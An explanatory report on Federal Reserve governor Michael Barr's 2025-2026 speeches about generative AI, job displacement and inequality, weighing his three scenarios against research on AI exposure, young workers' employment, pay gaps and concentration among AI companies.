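# Michael Barr on generative AI, job displacement, inequality and workforce policy

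## What has Michael Barr said about AI and jobs, and what futures does he describe?

Michael S. Barr is a member of the Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Since February 2025 he has given a series of speeches on generative AI (systems that produce text, code, images or other content) and how it may affect workers. He describes several possible futures without predicting which one will happen. He thinks AI has displaced few workers so far and will probably do a lot of good in the long run. But he worries about the transition, and wants society to prepare for it while adoption is still at an early stage.

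Barr became the Board's vice chair for supervision, its senior official for bank oversight, in July 2022. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced in January 2025 that he would step down from that post on February 28 and remain a governor, so he was still vice chair when he gave the first of the AI speeches. He says in a standing footnote that the views are his own and not necessarily those of his colleagues.

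### The speeches

Barr opened the series with *Artificial Intelligence* (Barr, 2025), a speech at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on February 18, 2025. He described two hypothetical futures for the whole economy, one of incremental progress and one of transformative change, and gave the labor force about a paragraph in each. That May, he applied the same two scenarios to work in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Barr, 2025), a speech at a conference of Iceland's central bank in Reykjavík. That speech is still his fullest account of which occupations might shrink and which might last. He still spoke of "two basic scenarios" in *AI and Central Banking* (Barr, 2025), a speech at a financial technology festival in Singapore in November 2025.

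Barr added a third possible future, in which progress stalls, in a speech to the New York Association for Business Economics on February 17, 2026 (Barr, 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). In July, at the Fed's conference on financial inclusion, he shifted his emphasis from the number of jobs to the distribution of income and wealth (Barr, 2026, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*).

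Barr took the same position in his autumn speeches. On September 29 he addressed the Detroit Economic Club (Newsroom America, *Fed Governor Barr to Speak on Economic Conditions and Monetary Policy*, 2026). Campbell (2026), in *Barr*, reported in American Banker that he saw no material effect on the labor market yet but wanted governments and businesses to prepare anyway. At Yale on November 12 he returned to inequality and was, in the words of Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), "not predicting but suggesting preparation." Four days later he spoke about financial stability, in what he counted as his fourth speech devoted exclusively to AI in a year (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, 2026).

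### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Barr expects AI to become a general-purpose technology, which economists define as one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. He cites the steam engine, electricity and the personal computer as examples. He thinks AI may also make research more efficient, as computers did.

The comparison is partly reassuring for workers because such technologies have been slow to change how firms operate. In New York, Barr said that electricity raised productivity in early 20th-century factories partly because owners changed how they designed them, and that this took decades. He also cited research on manufacturers which found that a firm's productivity follows a J-shape after it adopts new technology, falling at first and rising later if the firm survives.

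In Reykjavík, Barr described an occupation as a range of tasks that differ in how easily a machine can do them. He said AI will take over some tasks, help people with others, and create tasks that nobody does today. A programmer may hand routine code to an AI assistant and spend the time on design, and a lawyer may use AI for legal research and still argue the case. How employment changes depends on the relative size of these effects, which Barr does not estimate.

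In New York, Barr argued that AI should reach more kinds of work than earlier waves of automation because it acquires skills differently. Older automation needed rules that a person could write down. A robot can bolt on a car fender all day because someone has specified each movement. AI models learn from examples, so a developer with the right training data does not have to explain how to perform the task. Barr cites the economist David Autor, who has written about "Polanyi's paradox," the observation that people know how to do many things they cannot put into words. This made much office and professional work hard to automate, but learning from examples lowers that barrier. AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, lower it further, and AI combined with robots or vehicles could also do physical work.

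### The three scenarios of February 2026

Barr's New York scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how fast firms adopt it.

| | Gradual adoption | "Jobless boom" | Stalled progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Like earlier general-purpose technologies, perhaps a bit faster | Capabilities grow exponentially and adoption is extremely rapid | Capabilities stop improving much, or investment collapses |
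| Work affected | Some occupations disappear, others emerge, and AI enters many existing roles | Many professional, service, manufacturing and transportation jobs | Easy-to-learn tasks only |
| Employment | Unemployment may rise somewhat for a while, without mass joblessness | Layoffs soar, then many people leave the labor force | Barr describes no large effect |
| Wages | Real wages rise | Barr gives no path for wages, but demand for labor falls sharply | Barr gives no path for wages; the lift to productivity is modest and fades |

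In the gradual scenario, productivity grows at least as strongly as it did in the late 1990s and early 2000s. People still lose jobs, but slowly enough for students to choose different courses and for many workers to retrain. Barr had explained in Reykjavík that the pace matters because training is an investment, which is worthwhile only if workers can guess which skills employers will want and then use those skills long enough to recover the cost.

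In Barr's jobless boom scenario, that time is not available. AI agents take over professional and service work, and autonomous vehicles and robots do much of manufacturing and transport. Start-ups built around AI drive out firms that cannot adapt. Output grows enormously, but a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable." The remaining jobs are concentrated in a few manual or highly skilled trades and in roles where customers will pay extra for a person. Society would have to rethink the safety net because most households would have lost their usual claim on what the economy produces.

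Progress in AI could stall if developers run out of training data, electricity or capital, or if businesses that see no quick return lose interest. Barr mentioned one estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. If progress stalls, AI would resemble email or web search, indispensable in the office but not revolutionary. Barr says the main risk would then move from the labor market to the financial sector, as it did when investors overbuilt railroads in the late 19th century and fiber-optic networks in the early 2000s. Workers could still lose their jobs in a recession, including jobs that AI can't do. Barr had pointed out at the Council on Foreign Relations that the recession after the dot-com boom had widespread effects.

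Current adoption figures do not show which speed to expect. Barr cited a St. Louis Fed paper that found workers were adopting generative AI about as fast as they adopted computers after the IBM PC went on sale. In a Census Bureau survey, 17 percent of US businesses reported using AI in December 2025, as did about 30 percent of those with more than 250 employees. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed mostly large firms and found that 88 percent used AI. But most of those users were still experimenting or running pilots, so they had not yet reorganized anyone's job.

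### What changed from the two scenarios of 2025

Parts of the third scenario had appeared in Barr's earlier remarks. In Reykjavík, his gradual scenario included two possibilities. Firms might adopt AI at "a brisk, but not a breathless, pace," or the technology might advance quickly and then plateau for lack of computing power, data or energy. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he also included the risk of overhyped investment in his incremental scenario. In 2026 he separated these ideas into one scenario in which AI succeeds gradually and another in which it disappoints.

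Barr's description of rapid change shifted further toward pessimism. In February 2025, his transformative scenario focused on cures for genetic disease, fusion energy and self-healing materials. Some workers would lose their current jobs, though people might also have "many more choices about the work they do." In Reykjavík, he said more about the losses and quoted John Maynard Keynes on a future in which ever more people escape economic necessity. He warned that some people's earning power could fall so far that paid work would no longer be an option for them. A year after the first speech, he called this scenario a "jobless boom" and put the emphasis on layoffs and unemployability.

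He also became less specific about occupations. In Reykjavík he thought it plausible that even gradual adoption would leave fewer programmers, lawyers and commercial drivers. For the transformative scenario he added customer support, medical diagnosis, finance, factory work and retail. His New York version of the gradual scenario doesn't list occupations. In July 2026, however, he made one of his few statements that the loss of a particular kind of job was likely. He said AI would likely replace people whose only job was to write basic code, while giving more power to expert programmers and to people who had never learned to program.

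### Which future he thinks likeliest

Barr ranks the scenarios loosely. In New York he judged the research so far "more consistent with scenario 1," gradual adoption, but added that this did not rule out more extreme outcomes later. In his base case, disruptions are painful but relatively short, and then the labor market adjusts, new jobs appear and real wages rise. He wants people to take the possibility of a jobless boom seriously, but he does not estimate how likely it is.

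The evidence behind that ranking is weaker than it sounds, however good the studies are, because the first years of a jobless boom might look much like the first years of gradual adoption, with many pilot projects, little displacement overall and some trouble for entry-level workers. In Reykjavík, Barr said he would watch how firms use AI, what the systems can do, which jobs employers advertise, and how employment changes by occupation and industry to tell the two apart. He expects job openings to change before employment does. He also thinks different scenarios may come true in different sectors at different speeds, which is sensible, but it means that hardly any single result could count against his scheme.

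Some coverage of the New York speech blurred the difference between a scenario and a forecast. The headline of HR Grapevine's *'Jobless boom'* (2026) had the "Federal Reserve chief" warning that many could become unemployable. Barr has never chaired the Fed, and the article itself acknowledged that current indicators suggest gradual integration. Gioino's Fortune article, *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios* (2026), had "a giant population of 'unemployable' workers" in its headline but began with how AI could help job seekers. PYMNTS's *Fed Governor Barr Says Firms Using AI Are Moving Staff* instead reported the speech as news that companies were shifting employees to higher-value jobs. Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) presented three possible scenarios, which is closest to what Barr did.

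Barr's position had changed only slightly by November. In New York he had said that now was the time to consider the disruptions, while adoption was "in its early stages." At Yale he said nearly the same thing but called the stages "relatively early," as quoted in IANS's *US* (2026). He still saw "relatively little displacement." According to Reuters, he also said there were already signs of AI substituting for labor in some sectors, especially for younger and less experienced workers.

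### Work that might last

Barr does not expect every existing occupation to disappear, even if AI transforms the economy. In Reykjavík he gave three reasons. First, some jobs are hard or expensive to automate. Plumbers and mechanics, for example, need dexterity and must adapt to what they find on each job. Second, customers may insist on a human for some jobs, as patients may with doctors and therapists, or parents with teachers and caregivers. Third, the law will probably reserve some positions, such as judge and elected official, for people.

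Of these jobs, only the plumber's is protected by the limits of what machines can do. A patient may want a human doctor even where an AI system diagnoses better, and a country may keep human judges however well software reads statutes. Such jobs could therefore outlast very capable AI, but they depend on preferences and rules that people can change. Barr acknowledges that consumers may grow more comfortable with AI, that regulators may give it broader roles, and that the technology is advancing quickly. He says AI may therefore eventually automate an increasing share of the jobs that survive at first.

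At Yale, according to IANS, Barr said that AI might sooner automate tasks with clear boundaries and predictable outcomes, while work involving judgment, relationships, coordination or creativity was more likely to benefit from AI as a complement. This distinction differs from the old one between routine and nonroutine work, which he had said AI was breaking down, because nonroutine tasks can also have clear boundaries. Nobody can write out full rules for producing good software, for example, but a programming task may have a clear specification and a test that shows whether the program runs, which makes it well suited to AI that learns from examples.

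Judgment is the most doubtful item on his list, because Barr himself described agents in New York that mimic human reasoning and decision-making with limited supervision. If these agents keep improving, workers can use the Yale distinction to see which tasks are likely to be automated first, but it will be much less useful for predicting which will remain.

### The lump of labor

Barr argues that the fear of machines leaving people with nothing to do rests on what economists have long called the "lump of labor fallacy", the assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. In Reykjavík he traced the fear back to the Luddites, English textile workers who attacked looms in the early 19th century. He observed that computers and robots now do many of the tasks that people did in the 1950s, yet the unemployment rate is similar and a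 larger share of the population is in the labor force.

The history shows that automation does not have to cause lasting unemployment, but it is less useful for predicting how any particular group will fare. Overall labor force participation rose after the 1950s largely because women entered paid work, while men's participation fell.

Barr said in Reykjavík that technology creates new tasks which humans will perform, "at least initially." The qualifier matters because AI may later do those tasks itself. Earlier machines could not do most of the tasks they created, so employers had to hire people. In the same speech, Barr quoted the economist Anton Korinek's description of AI systems that master all cognitive work, "including new tasks that don't even exist yet." With such systems, the amount of work could keep growing while the part left for people shrank. Predicting this would not commit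 the lump of labor fallacy, because the prediction doesn't assume a fixed amount of work. Barr accepts that past job creation does not guarantee more of it, and he thinks AI's breadth makes it worth asking whether this time may be different.

Barr guesses that the new jobs might include managers of AI agents, specialists in collaboration between people and AI, ethicists, safety experts, and large numbers of people who install, maintain and teach the tools. He adds that we should expect to be surprised. In November 2026, he told the Yale audience that AI was already creating new occupations.

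His July examples are less persuasive. Barr said spreadsheet software such as Excel took over the lower-skilled parts of basic accounting and made accountants more productive. That is a fair example of augmentation, where a tool raises workers' output without replacing them. But it covers only the accountants who stayed, and leaves out the clerks who used to do the arithmetic.

His other example was social media. He said that, by some estimates, 12 million Americans earn a living as full-time influencers, something unimaginable a decade ago. His footnote cites a November 2023 LinkedIn post by Mark Schaefer, a marketing writer. Roughly 160 million people are employed in the United States, so the figure would make about one worker in thirteen a full-time influencer, which is very hard to believe. New technology has produced occupations that few people foresaw, such as influencing, but this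 figure doesn't show how many jobs such occupations can supply.

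## Does research on AI exposure and employment support his account of who is at risk?

Research partly supports Barr's account. Economists have found little displacement across the economy, as he says, but a growing employment gap for workers in their early twenties in occupations where AI can do much of the work. They disagree about how much of that gap AI caused. There is less evidence for his warning about lower- and middle-income jobs, though more than one would expect from a glance at the exposure rankings.

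### How an exposure score works

AI exposure measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually start with a list of the occupation's tasks, often from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. They judge, or have an AI model judge, whether AI could do each task or make it much faster. Then they calculate the share of tasks that are exposed, sometimes giving important tasks more weight.

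Suppose an insurance clerk has ten tasks, each taking four hours of a 40-hour week. AI could halve the time for four of them: drafting letters, summarizing claims, entering data and answering routine questions. It doesn't help with the other six, such as interviewing claimants and negotiating with repair shops. The clerk's exposure score is 4/10, or 0.4.

With AI, the clerk can do the same work in 32 hours. An office with five such clerks now has 160 hours of work a week instead of 200, which is enough for four people. If the number of claims stays the same, the manager may lay one clerk off. But if lower costs bring in 25 percent more claims, the office has 200 hours of work again and all five clerks keep their jobs. Since each clerk handles 25 percent more claims, the employer can afford to raise their pay. The score is 0.4 in both cases because it leaves out how much customers will buy.

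It also matters which four tasks AI speeds up. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson have argued that when technology takes over the easy parts of a job, fewer people may hold it, but they may earn more because the remaining work requires more expertise. If it takes over the expert parts, wages may fall.

### From what AI could do to how people use it

The oldest measure that Barr listed in his New York speech is by the economist Michael Webb. In 2020, Webb compared the wording of AI patents with the wording of job tasks and found that AI, unlike robots and earlier software, was aimed at high-skilled work. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked AI applications to 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension, and scored each occupation by how much it relies on them. Their 2023 ranking for language models put telemarketers first, with many university teachers close behind.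 Both measures rank occupations but don't estimate what share of jobs AI will eliminate, and both are now mainly of historical interest.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks directly in *GPTs Are GPTs*, which they circulated in 2023 and published in 2024. They had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. About 80 percent of US workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19 percent were in occupations where at least half were. One version of the exposure score gives half credit to tasks that would need extra software built around the model. If two of the insurance clerk's four exposed tasks needed such software, the clerk's score would be 0.3.

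These scores describe what AI could do. Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, instead measured how people use it by matching millions of Claude conversations to O*NET tasks. They reported in 2025 that in about 36 percent of occupations, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. They classified 57 percent of the use as augmentation, such as checking or improving a person's work, and 43 percent as automation.

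Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined the two approaches in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a report that Anthropic published in March. Their measure, "observed exposure," accounts for both what a language model could do in theory and what people use Claude for, and gives automated uses more weight. In computer and mathematical work, 94 percent of tasks were possible in theory, but only 33 percent were in actual use. Massenkoff and McCrory found that their measure predicts the government's employment projections, while Eloundou's ratings alone do not. This is only mildly encouraging, because the projections are forecasts and could be wrong too. The measure also depends on who uses Claude, so an occupation whose workers prefer another company's AI will look less exposed than it is.

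### Are lower- and middle-income jobs at risk?

In July, Barr warned that AI might eliminate some lower- and middle-income jobs while making people with higher incomes richer. But he said that, by the measures he cited, better-educated and better-paid workers are "much more exposed." The most exposed workers in Anthropic's study earn 47 percent more on average, according to SmarterX.

Barr pointed out that workers with little exposure to AI are better off if it mostly replaces labor but may be left behind if it mostly augments labor. This is right, but it doesn't fully resolve the tension, because a worker with little exposure might fall behind on pay but is unlikely to lose a job directly to AI. Barr's warning can come true only if many lower- and middle-income jobs are exposed.

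*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) lists bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists among relatively exposed jobs that are hard to do from home. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a college degree, employment rose overall but fell in the most exposed occupations, and the gap was visible for workers up to age 30. Experience may therefore protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates.

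The research gives Barr's warning some support if he means clerical and customer service jobs, but much less if he means low-paid work in general, because cleaning and manual labor are among the least exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age, and that employment has fallen more steeply for young women than for young men.

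### Young workers in payroll data

The main evidence that AI is already hurting some workers also comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. In New York, Barr cited the version that the three Stanford economists released in August 2025. They revised it a year later with data through June 2026. They use records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, and sort occupations into five groups by Eloundou's ratings.

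Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the other three groups, so it does not mean that 19 percent of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs.

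Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers came mainly from reduced hiring. Young workers have left their jobs at a lower rate since 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly diverged, although the data leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in some highly paid exposed jobs.

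They also used Anthropic's data to separate automation from augmentation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment was about 10 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of automated use. Augmentation had no such association, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment. This is the study's best evidence that AI is playing a part, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously vary with how people use Claude.

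One possible explanation is that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, more easily than tacit knowledge gained through practice. New graduates have a lot of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. The data tentatively support this explanation, since employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, even after Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for education. This complicates Barr's argument that AI can learn from examples what nobody can write down. AI may yet do so, but tacit knowledge still seems to protect the workers who have it.

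Massenkoff and McCrory found no effect on unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but they did find a 14 percent relative decline in young people starting jobs in them. That decline is barely statistically significant, and it could reflect people staying in their old jobs, changing careers or answering the survey inaccurately. When Barr said in July that AI may have made job entry harder, he cited only this paper, though the payroll study is stronger evidence.

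Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger used résumés and job ads covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, again because of slower hiring, while senior employment kept rising. The study has the advantage of comparing firms directly, but a company that recruits AI integrators may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

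### Other explanations for weak entry-level hiring

The Fed began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and some economists think this explains the weak hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than others such as construction. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap between the most and least exposed occupations almost unchanged, at 17.8 percentage points instead of 17.9. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss how higher rates affected office work.

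The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations. So neither technology companies' heavy hiring during the pandemic and later cutbacks, nor a 2022 tax change that made developing software more expensive, seems to explain much of it.

Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation for weak junior hiring, since it may make junior staff more difficult to train. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring shrinks considerably once they account for remote work. In the ADP data, accounting for it reduces the gap only to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect the results differ because the two teams used different data, but nobody has settled the question.

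Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap most, roughly halving it to 9.1 points. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. In a second sample, of firms tracked since 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that schools teach. This is plausible, but their data can't show whether it is true.

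Another objection is that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that employment trends in more and less exposed jobs already differed. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. They attribute about 13 points of that fall to the end of the pandemic boom, which leaves about 17 points that the end of the boom does not explain.

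The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health care and public administration. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also acknowledge that their estimates comparing workers within the same firm have become more sensitive to technical choices.

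AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some office jobs, but 19 percent is too uncertain an estimate of AI's effect on young Americans in general. Barr was about right in February when he said that AI "may be starting to adversely affect some groups."

### Reallocation inside firms

Barr also argued in New York that firms adopting AI were mostly moving workers around instead of laying them off. He cited Menaka Hampole and colleagues, who found that AI reduces a firm's demand for the most exposed occupations but also makes the firm more productive, so that it expands employment elsewhere. The two effects nearly cancel out. Their data cover 2010 to 2023, so the findings are mostly about older kinds of machine learning. They show that firms can adjust this way, but are weak evidence about how firms are responding to generative AI.

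In July, Barr cited more recent evidence, a survey of corporate executives that Salomé Baslandze and colleagues published in March 2026, to support the statement that there was little evidence of economy-wide job displacement. Executives should know whether they have cut staff because of AI, but they may be less likely to notice or report the junior positions they would otherwise have created. The payroll study finds the damage in those junior positions.

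Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a 2026 study of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers exposed to AI.

### Why a weak start can last

Losing a first job opportunity can lower a person's earnings for years. Barr cited research by Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz that followed Canadian graduates for years after they entered the labor market. Those who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9 percent less than those who did not. The gap halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. Recession graduates tended to start at lower-paying firms and caught up by moving to better ones, but those with weaker prospects moved more slowly.

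A slowdown caused by AI could be worse than a recession for the people it affects, because employers start hiring again when a recession ends. If firms permanently need fewer junior programmers, moving to a better firm will not help as much. Barr said in Reykjavík that AI might disrupt career ladders by automating entry-level tasks such as reviewing legal documents or drafting code. People learn by doing those tasks, so firms that stop hiring juniors may later find it hard to recruit experienced workers.

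### Barr's four signs in late 2026

The four signs that Barr proposed in Reykjavík for telling gradual adoption from transformation do not all point the same way.

Business use of AI is growing, but the growth looks mostly gradual. The share of firms using generative AI in McKinsey's survey rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025, though the more representative Census survey found much lower use. In *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (May 2026), Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, said that adoption was rising but that many firms had not reorganized their work around AI, and that most small firms reported unchanged labor costs.

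AI capabilities point much more toward rapid change. On one software engineering benchmark, the best score rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. By 2025, AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks, and newer models have scored well above that. The older exposure scores are therefore outdated, since a task that GPT-4 could not speed up may be easy for a current AI agent.

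Job openings are less useful as an early sign of displacement than Barr hoped. In July he cited a Fed study of job postings, published in March 2026, as further evidence that displacement was limited. But generative AI has made job ads easier to write, and employers may now post more jobs they have little intention of filling. Actual hiring is a better guide. In the ADP data, hiring has slowed since 2022 for all age groups and at all levels of exposure, so the extra decline for young workers in exposed occupations is better evidence about AI than the general slowdown.

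Employment by occupation has changed the most since Barr's speech. In May 2025, he said AI's effect was hard to find in the statistics. By February 2026, Cook (2026), in *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel*, saw lower demand for labor in certain occupations, though it was too soon to see an aggregate effect. Irwin (2026), in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*, reports that in a speech on September 28, Cook still saw limited evidence of widespread disruption and was more concerned about AI's effect on inflation.

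Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a monthly dashboard of employment by age and exposure, which could show whether the gap spreads to older workers. Workers aged 26 to 30 already have a gap of about 5 to 7 points between the most and least exposed occupations, though it is statistically significant in only one of the two ADP samples. Some of them were in the youngest group when ChatGPT came out, so they may still be affected by a weak start to their careers. A gap among workers in their forties would be harder to explain that way.

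## How does Barr think AI could change inequality and labor's share of income?

Barr thinks AI could narrow or widen inequality, and he does not say which is more likely. In New York, he said there was little evidence so far that AI had affected wage growth or the distribution of income gains. He expected AI's future effect to depend on whether it complements or replaces expertise within jobs, how it changes demand for well-paid occupations, and who owns it. The first two factors mostly affect wages, and much of the research he cites suggests they could narrow pay gaps. Ownership mostly affects wealth and income from capital, so AI could make pay more equal and still increase the country's overall inequality.

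### Wages, income and wealth

Suppose two colleagues each earn $60,000 a year in wages, and one also owns $500,000 of shares that pay $20,000 a year in dividends. The shareholder's income is $80,000 rather than $60,000, and their wealth differs by $500,000. If AI raises the price of the shares, the wealth gap grows even though neither colleague got a raise.

In July, Barr said that the highest-earning fifth of US households received 52 percent of all income in 2024, while the lowest-earning fifth received 3 percent. Wealth is even more unequal, partly because owners can reinvest their returns.

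Income and wealth do not always move together. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), a report on its Survey of Consumer Finances, found that median family income rose 7 percent after inflation while the mean fell 6 percent. Income inequality fell slightly because families near the top lost income. But Rugaber (2026), in *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, reports that the median net worth of the richest tenth rose 31 percent, to $3.6 million.

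### Pay gaps within a job

Barr's hope that AI will narrow pay gaps rests largely on studies in which it helped the weakest performers most. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks of the kind they did at work, such as short reports, and let a random half use ChatGPT for the second. Those who could use it took about 40 percent less time, and the quality of their work rose by 18 percent. People who had done badly on the first task improved most. Barr's July footnote for these two figures cites papers on customer support and programming, but the figures come from Noy and Zhang.

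In the customer support paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30 percent, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. One likely reason is that the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and passed their methods on to everyone else.

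Barr also cites Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who tested how using GPT-4 affected management consultants' work. Below-average consultants again gained more than above-average ones. But on a task the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

These are good studies of productivity, but a smaller gap in output need not mean a smaller gap in pay. According to the payroll data, companies have been hiring fewer inexperienced workers in exposed occupations, the same group that gained most in the customer support study. That study compared only employed agents, so it leaves out novices whom a company no longer needs to hire.

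The writing experiment is also weak evidence about people without degrees, because everyone in it had one. In July, Barr described AI as possibly "raising productivity the most for lower-skilled, less-educated workers," which goes beyond what Noy and Zhang tested. All three studies used models that are now years out of date, and a much better model might help novices even more or replace them.

### Who uses AI

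In an experiment, researchers decide who gets AI, but in ordinary life people with more education use it much more. In a Fed household survey that Barr cited, 43 percent of workers with graduate degrees said they had used AI within the past month, compared with 10 percent of workers with no education beyond high school.

A difference in use that large could cancel out the larger benefit to weaker workers. Suppose AI makes a less educated user 30 percent more productive and a user with a graduate degree only 10 percent more productive. At the survey's rates of use, the average gain would be 3 percent for the less educated group (0.10 × 30) and 4.3 percent for those with graduate degrees (0.43 × 10).

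The experiments compare stronger and weaker workers in the same job, while the survey compares people who mostly hold different jobs, so their results don't conflict. AI could easily narrow the gap between two call center agents while widening the one between lawyers and cleaners. A cleaner may not use AI because it helps little with cleaning, in which case training or cheaper access would not change much.

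Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said at a Harvard event in September 2026 that AI could help novices perform like experts, but he expected inequality to grow because the people adopting it were mainly well-paid and highly skilled. Zhao Ying (2026) reported his remarks in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Barr also raised the possibility in July that workers with the most advanced and expensive models would pull ahead of those with basic ones.

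### Demand for different occupations

AI could also narrow wage gaps. Barr said in New York that one paper showed AI could automate higher-paying information jobs and raise relative demand for jobs that pay less and require less education. His footnote cites Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*.

Researchers used language models to measure how exposed occupations had been to new technology over almost two centuries, and combined the results with census data on employment. Over the 20th century, new technology consistently raised demand for occupations with more educated, higher-paid workers and a larger share of women. But the technology was changing, with patents related to cognitive tasks growing from roughly 8 percent of all patents in 1850 to about 36 percent in 2010, according to NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*, a summary of their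 paper.

Liu and colleagues then used these historical patterns and a model whose parameters they set to fit data to explore several medium-run scenarios for AI. The model predicts that AI will reverse the old trend and favor occupations whose workers are less educated, lower-paid and more often male.

The prediction therefore assumes that AI will mainly take over cognitive work and will affect demand for workers much as earlier technologies did. Both assumptions are reasonable for the next few years. They fit Barr's gradual scenario better than his jobless boom scenario, in which robots and autonomous vehicles also take over manual work.

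Even if the prediction is right, lower-paid workers may not be better off. If a paralegal earns $30 an hour and a warehouse worker earns $20, the paralegal earns 50 percent more. If AI cuts the paralegal's wage to $25, the difference falls to 25 percent, but the warehouse worker still earns $20 and could end up worse off if former paralegals start applying for warehouse jobs. Because AI would favor occupations with more men, the gap between men's and women's pay might also widen while the overall wage gap narrowed.

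### Concentration among AI companies

Barr's main argument that AI could widen inequality is that a few companies may come to dominate it. He relies on *Concentrating Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by the economist Anton Korinek and the researcher Jai Vipra.

Training a leading AI model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. If a developer spends $1 billion on training, the cost per customer is $100 with 10 million customers but only $10 with 100 million. This economy of scale lets the larger company charge less or spend more on its next model. There are also economies of scope, because one general model can write code, answer customers and summarize contracts, so its owner can enter many markets without starting over. User data adds to the advantage if the company can use it to improve the model.

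Barr adds that the company with the best AI model can use it to develop the next one, so its lead may grow instead of fading. He said in July that the advantage of today's leaders "may prove to be unprecedented."

The argument shows why small companies will struggle to build leading models, but not that one or two companies must dominate the market. Several very large companies can all reach the necessary scale, and a research lead lasts only if rivals cannot copy the results or find them independently. Korinek and Vipra describe current competition among the leading developers as fierce, but they worry that the market could later tip toward one developer.

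At Yale, Barr named two forces working against concentration. Competition among AI companies had so far kept access relatively broad, and some businesses might meet most of their needs with smaller language models, IANS reported. A plumbing company that uses AI to write invoices, for example, doesn't need the best model. Reuters quoted Barr as saying that AI might become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" if competition continues.

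A small model is less likely to be good enough in a negotiation when the other side has a better one. According to Zhao, McCrory said Anthropic had found that stronger models systematically got better terms when they negotiated with weaker ones, and that people did not notice the imbalance. A small supplier could have an AI system that handles all its paperwork well and still lose money whenever it bargains with a large customer.

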